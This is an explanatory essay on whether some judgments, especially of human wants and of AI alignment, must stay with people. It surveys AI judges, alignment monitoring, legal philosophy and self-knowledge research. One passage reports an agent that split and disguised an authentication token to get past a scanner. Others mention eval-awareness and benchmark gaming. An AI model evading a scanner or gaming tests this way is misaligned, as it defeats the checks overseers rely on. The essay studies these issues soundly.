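# Whether any category of judgment must remain with humans in principle

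## AI judges and the question of what can be handed to them

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates the output or conduct of a person or another AI. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, use AI judges to grade answers, compare models, supply the reward signal in training and monitor agents at work. Some of these verdicts concern alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and the human wants, interests or instructions it ought to serve. As AI judges improve, people let them decide more kinds of questions. Some hold that certain judgments must stay with people however good the machines become, above all judgments of what humans want and whether an AI is aligned with them. Others hold that machines can take over every kind of judgment once they judge well enough.

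A category of judgment is a class of verdicts that share a question and a standard. Verdicts on whether a proof is valid form one category, and verdicts on whether a model is aligned form another. A handover is the transfer of the deciding verdict in a category from humans to AI judges. A hospital makes a handover if it acts on a machine's reading of a scan without asking the doctor, but not if the doctor consults the machine's reading and then makes up her own mind.

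### From a piece of work to a verdict

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the simplest kind of AI judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing being evaluated, C is the context that someone supplies with it, and ŷ is the verdict. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program and leave the customer database alone. Then x is the record of what the agent did, and C contains the user's instruction and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, perhaps with a few graded examples. The judge, itself a language model, takes in x and C and returns a score, a preference between two attempts, or a written critique. The question and the standard are both part of C, so someone has to supply them.

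A judge of this kind sees only the record. The agent's transcript may show every test passing while the files on disk are broken, and the judge cannot discover this by reading more carefully. Newer judges therefore gather additional evidence. At step t, the judge's state s_t contains the work, the context and whatever it has found so far. The judge picks an action a_t (rerun the tests, open the database log, look up a cited paper), receives an observation o_t, and updates the state. When it stops at step T, it computes the verdict ŷ = g(s_T) from everything in its state. The extra work is not always worthwhile. You et al. compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

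People mostly assess AI judges by comparing their verdicts with human ones. You and colleagues describe human verdicts as the long-standing reference standard and the AI judge as a scalable proxy for human preference. By this standard, an AI verdict that departs from the human one counts as wrong, even if it reflects something the humans overlooked.

Developers put up with a proxy because human grading is slow and expensive, human graders disagree with one another, and there is too much to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, into how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a message board with some 1.2 million file fragments.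 If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about thirty working years to read them. METR used AI instead. It spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, and OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, divides alignment measurement into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and use, and adversarial auditing, or stress-testing a model to bring out misbehavior.

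The fixed tests score how each model responds to prepared situations. One suite measures how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how they should behave. OpenAI reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Such numbers are useful for comparing models, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, a problem the December account discusses as "eval-awareness". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

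Monitoring covers training, use inside the company, and simulated deployment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the internal system as a stack of automated layers. Probes first pick up signals from the model's internal activity, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. People become involved after these layers. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

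The monitors have to follow long stretches of work, because single steps can look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the case of an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token. The agent then cut the token into two fragments, disguised them and rebuilt the credential while its program ran, so that the scanner never met the whole string. After this and similar incidents the company withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that reviews the entire trajectory. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more than before, and what they missed was of low severity. (OpenAI did not state whether people or models made that last judgment, which is a pity, since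 it is exactly the sort of verdict in dispute.)

In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI described using reasoning models to search real conversations for ones in which the assistant had failed its user. The models rely on small signs in the user's reactions, and they can identify failures the user hasn't noticed. They are therefore judging whether a person got help when that person hasn't made the judgment themselves.

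Humans still decide at several points. When the trajectory monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. Staff respond to what the four automated layers escalate. The company decided to withdraw the long-running model and later to restore limited access. Outsiders also have a part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement in which the research group's staff work onsite and assess how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designers did not intend).

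Most of these human decisions come late, on cases that machines have already selected. If every layer passes a session as harmless, no person reviews it unless one of OpenAI's audits of internal traffic happens to pick it up. Machines have therefore largely been handed the judgment that nothing is wrong, which must be by far the most common verdict. People still make the final judgment that something is wrong and decide what to do about it.

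### Not good enough yet, or never

There are many warnings about AI judges, and it matters whether they apply in practice or in principle. A warning applies in practice if today's judges are not good enough for a category of judgment, and in principle if no improvement would make them good enough. The two can sound alike because both tend to end with advice to keep a human in charge.

In METR's investigation, AI agents did much of the analysis, and the report described them as often unreliable. Hall and Thompson ask how the team could know that its AI was giving a true account of what the other AI had done. If someone built an AI investigator with a long record of accurate findings, checked against cases where the truth was known, METR's complaint would no longer apply. METR did not argue that reading transcripts is by its nature a human job.

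Other prominent warnings also concern problems that might be solved. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, but she calls the science nascent, which suggests it may mature. You et al. list cost, reliability, safety and governance as open challenges for AI judges. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also mentions that in alignment training, an AI usually checks a model's actions against the written standard. He considers this method brittle because it depends on how much the training oversight covers and how well the model generalizes to new situations, both of which could improve.

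The warnings are still urgent, because a company deciding what to deploy has good reason to care if an AI judge is unreliable today. But no number of warnings about current systems can show that a category of judgment must always remain with humans.

### The two views

Say that a category is delegable if AI judges of some quality could take over its deciding verdict and nothing that the verdict was for would be lost. The two positions are then:

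- **Reservation view:** at least one category of judgment is not delegable to AI judges of any quality.
- **Full-delegation view:** every category of judgment is delegable to AI judges of some quality.

"Quality" has to mean something one could describe beforehand, such as accuracy, honesty or consistency. If "good enough" just meant "good enough to be handed the category", the full-delegation view would be true by definition and of no interest. (The reservation view has its own version of the trick, which is to count being human as one of the qualities of a good judge.)

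The security writer Bruce Schneier holds the first view. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), he draws the line between decisions based on fact and decisions based on judgment. Whether a tumor is cancerous is a question of fact, and anyone would choose the more accurate diagnosis, whether it came from a human or a machine. He expects such questions to follow the same course as chess, where the best player was once a human, then a human with a computer, and is now a computer alone. He thinks there is no factual answer to what immigration policy should be, or to how to weigh one person's right to play music against another's right to quiet. Machines might apply the rules once people have worked them out, and send the hard cases back to people. He writes that the fundamental value judgments "will likely remain our domain."

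The word "likely" makes this sound like a forecast, but he argues from principle that greater accuracy doesn't help where there is no fact to get right. One of his readers, Keith Douglas, raised this ambiguity in the comments. If the line only means that humans are better at ethics and politics for now, what happens when someone claims that a system has become better? People once thought that only humans could play grandmaster chess, too.

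Schneier's argument also has a gap. If no answer to the immigration question is correct, then a machine's answer is not incorrect either, and nothing yet follows about who should decide. To conclude that humans must, Schneier needs a further premise about what human verdicts do. It might be that they make an answer right, or that they are acts, like consent, that only certain people can perform, and not just evidence. Another commenter, A Nonny Bunny, disputed the claim that no answer is correct, arguing that once society settles how to combine its members' values, there probably is an objectively best policy, and AI would find it more easily than people do. This is a real objection to Schneier's example, though it still leaves the decision about how to combine the values with humans.

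Holders of the full-delegation view are harder to quote, partly because critics have often described the view for them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI with the final say over humanity's future. This is a much bigger transfer than handing over a single category of judgment, but it includes the judgment of whether the AI is aligned, because a human finding that the system is misaligned would no longer decide anything. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expects this outcome. He told her that he would prefer a different one but cannot see any other once superintelligence exists. According to Williams, Teslo puts support for handover at 30 to 40% of the AI safety community, but this is one critic's estimate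 and deserves limited weight.

Even a convinced handoverist need not hold the full-delegation view in every category. An AI with complete power might still treat each person's word as final on what that person wants, which would leave that category with humans. Someone can also expect a handover and still think that something would be lost by it, as Teslo's lab employee plainly does. He attests to the pressure toward full delegation more than he advocates it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but feels the same pressure, because the only less bad alternative he knows of is to refrain from building superintelligent AI.

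In their statements, the labs do not call for full delegation. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of an AI aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems", which is compatible with humans keeping the last word. Four years later, Pachocki wants an automated researcher to work on alignment, with people remaining part of the loop. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports handover, though Williams does not believe him.

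### What would refute each view

On the full-delegation view, every category of judgment could be handed to AI judges without loss if the judges were good enough. On the reservation view, at least one category could not be, however good the judges were. Exactly one of these views is true, and a single category that can't be handed over without loss is enough to settle the matter in favor of reservation.

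That makes the burdens of proof unequal. To refute the claim that all judgment can be delegated, someone has to identify one category that cannot be, and give a reason that holds however skilled the judge is. Test results alone cannot establish this, because a better judge may succeed where today's fails. Refuting the claim that some category must stay with humans requires a general argument about what judging is, since it has to cover every category, including ones nobody has thought of. Successful handovers are not enough, because they only rule out individual candidates.

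The asymmetry also means that the reservation view could be true because of a category that has little to do with AI alignment. If the only judgment that can never be handed over were a patient's consent to her own operation, the view would be true, but an AI developer would learn almost nothing from it about who should decide whether a model is aligned. The claim that alignment verdicts must stay with humans is separate and stronger. It is also easier to refute, because someone would only need to describe an AI judge that could decide them with nothing lost, even if nobody can build it yet.

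## Three ways in which a verdict can belong to humans

Whether a reason for keeping a category of judgment with humans could survive every improvement in AI judges depends on why the human verdict counted in the first place. Suppose a person judges that p, where p might be "this tumor is cancerous", "this joke is funny" or "the surgeon may operate". Her verdict can matter in three ways:

- **Evidential role:** p is true or false independently of her verdict, and the verdict matters because it is a good indicator of which.
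- **Constitutive role:** her verdict makes p true, so no independent fact exists for it to miss.
- **Authorizing role:** her verdict is an act, such as consenting or setting a goal, that only someone with standing can perform.

A purely evidential role can't support the reservation view, because it rests on a comparison. If a doctor reads 90% of scans correctly and a machine reads 97% correctly, a hospital that has to act on one reading should act on the machine's. The doctor may still be useful, since she may catch some tumors that the machine misses. Her reading stops adding anything only when

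P(p | a, h) = P(p | a)

where a is the machine's verdict and h is hers. That is, for someone who already knows the machine's verdict, hers no longer changes the probability. But the hospital needn't wait for that point. It can give the machine her reading as one more piece of evidence and let the machine decide. And however accurate she is, one can describe a machine at least as accurate, and with that machine the hospital would lose nothing that it wanted her verdict for.

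Accuracy doesn't help in the same way with the other two roles. If a verdict makes something true, there is no prior fact for a better judge to detect. And when a verdict is an act, even a perfect forecast of it doesn't perform it. These two roles can therefore support the claim that some judgments must remain with humans in principle. They may not support it in a given case, because the verdict's force may come from something other than a human having delivered it.

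### The scorer and the score

People sometimes express a constitutive claim by saying that a thing just is whatever humans say it is. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticized a claim of this form in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some legal theorists had argued that the law is what the courts say it is, since nobody within the legal system can correct the highest court. Hart compared the court to the scorer in a game.

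Players can manage without a scorer by applying the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final, disputes end sooner, and a player's own count no longer affects the result. But the scoring rule does not change, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. He may be drunk, or make an honest mistake, and record a run when the batsman never moved. The run still counts because his ruling is final, but the ruling is wrong.

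Hart then imagines another game, "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. This scorer cannot make a mistake, because there is nothing for him to get right. In the ordinary game, a player who disagrees with the scorer is applying the same rule and may be correct, but in scorer's discretion he can only predict what the scorer will announce.

This contrast gives us a test for AI judges, which is whether the AI could be right when it disagrees with a human. If it could, the human verdict is evidence about something else, even if the human has the last word. If the AI could only have mispredicted the human, the human verdict is constitutive. Developers who grade AI judges by their agreement with people treat every disagreement as a misprediction. For a question like whether a program works, this is a convenience, and nobody thinks the graders'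 approval makes the program work.

Real offices usually mix the two games. Any rule, in Hart's view, has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where someone has to choose. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but the people who made it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. They haven't settled whether peace and quiet matter more than the child's pleasure, so an official who rules on the toy car is making their aim more definite, and there was no answer for him to discover. (*Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion and denied only that it turns their work into scorer's discretion.)

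Hart traces the fringe of unclear cases to two human limits, ignorance of future facts and unsettled aims, which result partly from that ignorance. A capable machine might greatly reduce the ignorance by listing the awkward cases in advance. Someone would still have to choose between keeping the park quiet and allowing toy cars. It doesn't follow that the choice must stay with whoever made the rule, or even with people. Legislatures already leave such choices to others, as when they require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let an administrative body set it.

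### Findings and exercises of power

In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin classified the acts people perform in speaking. A verdictive delivers a finding about a fact or value, based on evidence or reasons, as when an umpire calls a batsman out or a doctor gives a diagnosis. An exercitive is a decision that something is to be so, rather than a judgment that it is so. Appointing, pardoning, vetoing and voting are exercitives. A court issues a verdictive when it assesses damages and an exercitive when it awards them.

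Exercitives include more than authorizing verdicts. Austin also counted advising and warning, which need no special standing and which chatbots routinely do. Only some exercitives, such as pardoning, depend on who performs them.

A jury's guilty verdict is both a finding, which can be wrong on the evidence, and an exercise of official power, which makes the defendant a convicted felon. The philosopher John Searle called such utterances assertive declarations, because they describe a state of affairs and also bring it about. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) discusses the legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter's objection that if a guilty verdict brings about the guilt it describes, then a wrongly convicted man really is guilty. Distinguishing what the man did from his legal status answers the objection. Whether he committed the crime was a fact before the trial began, and the jury can get it wrong.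 His legal guilt depends on the verdict and lasts until someone overturns it.

A machine could therefore take over the finding and leave the conviction to the jury. *Sullivan v. Louisiana* suggests that it could not take over both by working out what the jury would have decided. The judge at a murder trial had given the jury a defective definition of reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court (1993) refused to infer the verdict that a properly instructed jury would have reached, however inescapable the findings supporting it. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous court that an appeals court could conclude at most that a jury would surely have convicted, while the Sixth Amendment requires "an actual jury finding of guilty".

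By this reasoning, a machine that predicted juries perfectly would still not have convicted anyone. But the reasoning rests on one constitutional guarantee, which Americans could amend, and many countries try murder cases without a jury. The case shows that a legal system can give a power to certain people whether or not someone else would use it more accurately, but not that every legal system must do so.

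### Whether it is so because people judge it so

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. They disagree about the explanation. Euthyphro thinks that acts are pious because the gods love them, and Socrates thinks that the gods love them because they are pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright turned this contrast into a test of whether judgments determine the facts or track them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out. For a quality F, a thing x, a person S and good conditions for judging C, the starting point is

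C → (x is F ↔ S judges that x is F)

Under good conditions C, x is F exactly when S judges that it is. Euthyphro and Socrates could both accept this. Wright argues that the judgments determine the facts only if four requirements are met. First, anyone who has the concept F must be able to know, without investigation, that the equivalence holds. Second, the description of C mustn't amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Third, that description mustn't presuppose which things are F. Fourth, there must be no other explanation of why judgment and fact agree.

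Wright thinks red passes, with C covering conditions like normal eyesight and the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Shape fails because measuring a surface overrides how square it looks, and people had to learn from experience that careful looking and careful measuring agree. Pain fails for a different reason. A person may never be wrong about whether she is in pain, but that is because she is directly aware of the pain, not because her judgment creates it. So someone can be infallible about a fact, perhaps including facts about her own wants, without her judgment making it true.

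Even where human responses settle what counts as red, a particular human verdict can be mistaken. A color-blind inspector, or one working in bad light, may call a red tile brown. Philosophers call concepts like red response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Philip Pettit contrasts two theories of these concepts in *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005). On the theory Johnston explored, redness is a disposition to look red to people in suitable conditions. On the theory Pettit prefers, the way things look to people explains how the word "red" came to pick out a property, which may be purely physical, such as a pattern of reflected light.

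On either theory, an instrument could sort tiles better than the inspector, by predicting how they look to people in the one case and measuring the physical property in the other. In *Siding with euthyphro*, Ásta (2010) defends the stronger claim that, given certain assumptions, response-dependence can show that a property is conferred on things, and isn't merely a matter of how people talk or know about them. That is closer to what the constitutive role needs, but it still doesn't protect the inspector's job, because what matters is how people respond in good conditions, and the inspector's verdict on a particular tile is only evidence of that.

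The constitutive claim seems about as plausible for jokes as for anything, since it is hard to see what being funny could be apart from amusing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* describes a dispute over which response is relevant. Wright prefers the judgment that something is funny to the feeling of amusement, because he thinks someone without the concept couldn't be amused. David Lewis raised a difficulty for the parallel view of value. If valuing something were only believing something about it, the concept would not explain why valuing is a favorable attitude.

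Suppose amusement is what counts. An AI that is never amused then contributes nothing to making a joke funny. It could still know which jokes are funny, by predicting who would laugh, and a joke that nobody has told yet may be funny already. A producer who needs ten good jokes for a show would lose nothing by letting such an AI choose them. (The audience will want to do its own laughing, but nobody was proposing to delegate that.)

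The constitutive role therefore reserves a verdict to humans only if their actual response matters, and not just the response they would have given. The two can differ, as in Johnston's example of a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If someone turns on the light to judge its color, the chameleon turns green. So it is red now, although anyone who looked at it in good light would judge it green. Wright's formula avoids this problem because it applies only when C holds, so it implies nothing about the chameleon while the room is dark. Human values may be similar. If a debate would change what people care about, the conclusions they would reach after it aren't yet their values.

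### The predicted election

A patient's consent to an operation is close to a pure case of the authorizing role. A surgeon who can predict with certainty that she would agree still doesn't have her agreement. Her decision counts even if she consents to an operation that harms her or refuses one that would have saved her. Consent does require some judgment, since a patient who has no idea what the surgeon is proposing hasn't really consented.

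Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make a similar argument about communities. They assume that AI is better than human researchers at the core tasks of science, and consider the objection that an AI that understood human values perfectly should be allowed to choose the research questions. They grant that an AI might understand those values perfectly, but compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI knew for sure who was going to win, they argue, it could not simply declare a winner without a vote, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens having debated and cast their ballots.

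Researchers already use machines to estimate how people would vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests six language models on political preferences collected during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. With small samples (under 30%), adding the models' predictions estimated the population's preferences better than the sample alone. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) study how to automate decisions by learning a model of each person's preferences and then combining the predictions. They look for voting rules that would probably give the same result on these noisy predictions as on people's true preferences.

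That is a sensible aim if a vote is a way of finding out what people prefer. If the predictions were perfect, the virtual vote would always match the real one, so anything the real election still added would not be information about who wins.

Heidari and Mohseni give two reasons to think that it does add something. The first is that voting confers authority. The second, which they take from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, is that a community settles what matters to it by deliberating, rather than by discovering values that were already fixed. This would make deliberation constitutive of the community's values, but it does little to show that people would judge better than a perfect predictor. An AI that can foresee what the community would conclude already has the right answer. At most, as with the chameleon, the community does not hold those values until it has deliberated. People would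 then have to do the deliberating themselves, but that would not make their judgment more accurate than the AI's.

The election example shows that an act, voting, is reserved for humans. By hypothesis, the AI can predict perfectly who would win, but who is to govern isn't settled until people vote. One could call the vote a judgment, and then the reservation view would be true, since a winner announced without a vote would lack what the election was meant to provide. But the view would then be true for a reason unrelated to how well humans judge. A citizen who copies an AI's recommendation onto her ballot has voted as validly as anyone else.

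Heidari and Mohseni go further and ask that people set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, endorse for reasons they can state the ones they adopt, and keep real authority to reject any of them. These demands would preserve much human judgment, but the comparison with elections doesn't support them, because voters don't have to give reasons.

Other objections to replacing elections depend more on circumstances. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, observe that the legitimacy of a collective decision depends on the losers accepting it. People might reject an announced forecast, but they might also get used to it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) discusses Multivac, Isaac Asimov's fictional computer that works out an election result by questioning a single voter. Two of the paper's objections are that citizens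 can't give informed consent to a process they can't interpret and that language models can't answer for their choices. The first would lose force if people learned to interpret the process.

The second might not last either. Heidari and Mohseni note that communities confer the standing to be held responsible, and have changed their minds before about who has it. If future AI systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to deny them that standing. So the authorizing role reserves acts for those with standing, who for now are human. But an AI could not give itself that standing, so the first grant would have to come from people.

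### Lending authority and giving it away

People with standing can also act through others. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines giving each voter a personal AI, trained on her beliefs and preferences, that debates and votes for her in a legislature of millions. It could ask her to vote directly on the issues she cares about most. Unlike the output of a model that merely predicts her, the vote of a proxy she has appointed can count as hers, just as an agent's signature can bind a client. A machine can then perform even an authorizing act, but the appointment remains hers, as does the power to end it if the arrangement allows it.

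Governments have long delegated authority to administrative agencies, which are more expert than the legislatures that create them and may drift from their original purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI systems to these agencies. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance. The public can comment on proposed rules. Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision is correct can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons.

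Caputo suggests that an AI might similarly propose the thresholds at which a developer must test its systems comprehensively, while an accountable human accepts or rejects them. He adds that society might want humans to design the most critical thresholds, or at least to closely instruct and oversee the AIs that do, because of those thresholds' significance for human life. That significance is a reason to demand very reliable judges, but it would not be a reason to require human ones if AIs became reliable enough.

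Delegated authority can be taken back. From 1984 US courts deferred to agencies' interpretations of their governing statutes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice. But a delegation need not be revocable. Hart distinguishes two kinds of supreme power that a parliament might have. The British Parliament can repeal anything an earlier Parliament enacted, so it cannot bind its successors. Another parliament might have the power to limit its successors forever, which it could use only once. Both arrangements are logically possible, and which one a country has depends on what its officials accept. Hart also considers an argument that Parliament could abolish itself and transfer all its powers to the Manchester Corporation, the city's local government.

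People who give authority to AI judges face the same choice. They can keep the power to take it back, or they can give it away permanently. Reserving the authorizing role for humans doesn't rule out the second option, because giving authority away is itself an exercise of authority.

A delegation can also be revocable only on paper. Hart imagines a statute that fixes engineers' pay and provides that no later bill on the subject takes effect unless the Engineers' Union approves. Parliament may still legislate, but in practice the union can keep the pay where it is. A rule that nobody may remove an AI judge without that judge's agreement would work the same way. An arrangement with no such rule might too, if people had to rely on the AI judge to tell them when it was failing. Caputo's requirement that AI systems explain their decisions would help here only if people could tell the real reasons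 from invented ones. He thinks interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, and monitoring of their written reasoning might eventually offer a better guarantee than human agencies do.

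## Whether people are the final authority on what they want

If any judgment has to stay with people, the likeliest candidate is a person's judgment of what she herself wants. The strongest argument for reserving it has three premises:

1. A person's own sincere judgment settles what she wants.
2. Nobody else, human or machine, can make that judgment for her.
3. If only one person can make the judgment that settles a question, nobody else can take over the deciding verdict on it.

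One argument is that AI judges can't take over judgments of what a person wants, because her own judgment settles the matter. This works only if her judging that she wants something makes it so. Nobody needs to dispute that others can't make her judgment for her, since a machine that judges that she wants tea has made its own judgment and not hers. But if her judgment settles the matter only because she knows her own mind best, it is evidence of what she wants, and a judge that knew her mind better could replace her.

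### Why a person's word about herself carries weight

First-person authority is the special standing of a person's own statements about what she thinks, feels or wants. If she tells a friend that she wants to leave a party, the friend can beg her to stay, but it would be odd for the friend to reply that she doesn't want to leave. Most philosophers accept that people have this authority, but they disagree about where it comes from. Whether a machine could ever have it too depends on the answer.

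The traditional explanation for a person's authority on what she wants is privileged access, meaning that she can look into her own mind and others can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), few if any philosophers now think that this makes people infallible about all their mental states. Its example is Kate, who believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Some philosophers compare introspection to an inner sense that scans a person's mind much as her eyes scan a room. David Armstrong, who held this view, accepted that such a scanner could in principle be linked to someone else's mind. A person's privileged access would then depend on how the scanner is connected, and a machine with the right connection could share it.

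In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that appeals to a special way of knowing explain nothing, because they leave open why people should see any better when they look inward. He looked to language to explain why people know their own thoughts better than others do. Suppose a speaker says "Wagner died happy", and both he and his listener know that he holds the sentence true. If the speaker also knows what his words mean, he knows what he believes. The listener has to work out their meaning from the speaker's actions, other remarks and background, and may get it badly wrong. The speaker can make mistakes too, but he can't be wrong in general about what he means, because then nobody could interpret him. Anyone who interprets a speaker therefore has to presume that he usually knows what he means, and so what he thinks.

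A speaker would have this advantage even over someone who shared her language exactly. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* imagines identical twins who speak exactly the same version of their language. Each knows what the other's words mean, but the speaker still knows what she means in a different way, without inference. An AI that had learned to talk exactly like her would be in the position of the other twin.

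Davidson's explanation fits wants less well, though. He assumes that the speaker knows he holds the sentence true, but whether someone knows she has a want is often in doubt. The Stanford entry describes an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, in which a woman standing by her son's crib finds herself thinking "have another". She knows what the words mean, but not whether they express a longing or a daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. She infers this from evidence, and someone else with the same evidence could infer it too.

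Richard Moran's account gives the reservation view more support. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), he separates theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering something that was already there, and a deliberative one, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up her mind. Many questions that sound theoretical are deliberative in practice. When she is asked whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the clouds, not herself, and in reaching a conclusion she forms the belief she reports. Victoria McGeer, whom the Stanford entry quotes, compares such a person to the driver of a car, who knows where it is going because she is steering, though a passenger may see this perfectly well too.

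If wanting worked like this, her judgment would itself determine what she wants, as the argument requires. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, shows why it often doesn't. Someone can decide that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive, without any breakdown of reason. She could ask instead whether cycling attracts her, but to answer that, she must already know something about her desires. Webber also quotes Moran's concession that his account of belief carries over to some desires only with "substantial modifications".

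"Want" can mean either an inclination that a person finds in herself or a resolution that she forms. The philosopher Lucy O'Brien, discussing Moran, distinguishes the authority a person has because she knows best from the authority she has because the matter is up to her. A person's resolutions are up to her, but she can at most know best about her inclinations, and whether she does is partly an empirical question.

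### What people get wrong about themselves

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the best-known evidence against self-knowledge. In one study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

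In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

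These are mistakes about the causes of a preference. A shopper can be wrong about why she prefers the stockings on the right and still be correct that she prefers them. The Stanford entry records that Wilson later conceded the original argument was wrong about responses that the conscious self causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the stocking study tested only knowledge of the psychological causes behind deciding, not introspection of deciding itself.

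Some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed deal more directly with wants and feelings. In a 1967 study by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they thought were their own heartbeats. The beat sped up before electric shocks but never when a snake appeared. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds and knew they were meaningless. But the two groups' answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no such difference. The first group may not have noticed that their fear had dropped, or they may have been just as afraid but more willing to put up with it. If the first explanation is right, their behavior was better evidence of their fear than their answers were.

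None of this shows that outsiders judge better. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to misreport what had influenced them, but their own predictions of the influences were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They identified the actual influences by running the experiment with and without each one. An AI judge would need evidence of that kind to correct people about themselves, not just a plausible theory of human nature.

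*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people keep track of their choices. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. In some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the faces, then asked participants to explain their choice. Many failed to notice and explained why they had picked a face they had turned down, an effect the researchers called choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, interviews afterwards indicated that participants had missed the swap and weren't simply too embarrassed to mention it.

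The result also holds for things people can taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then switched the contents of the containers before a second sampling. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

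A taster who praises a jam she rejected, thinking it's the one she chose, is mistaken about her choice, and anyone who watched the switch knows it. It's less clear that she is mistaken about what she likes now, since she has just tasted the grapefruit jam and may enjoy it. Her original preference may have been so weak that a second spoonful changed it. If so, the experiment is evidence that some preferences are too weak for anyone to report accurately, including the person who has them.

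### Wants that take shape when someone asks

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. They offered people two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Both answers were sincere, but they imply opposite rankings. Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference while answering rather than report one they already had.

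Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, a lecture at MIT, pairs Nisbett and Wilson's work with what Dan Ariely and colleagues named "coherent arbitrariness". Ariely's team asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last digits of their social security numbers, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. They still bid more for the better of two similar products, so their offers were coherent, but the general level came from an irrelevant number.

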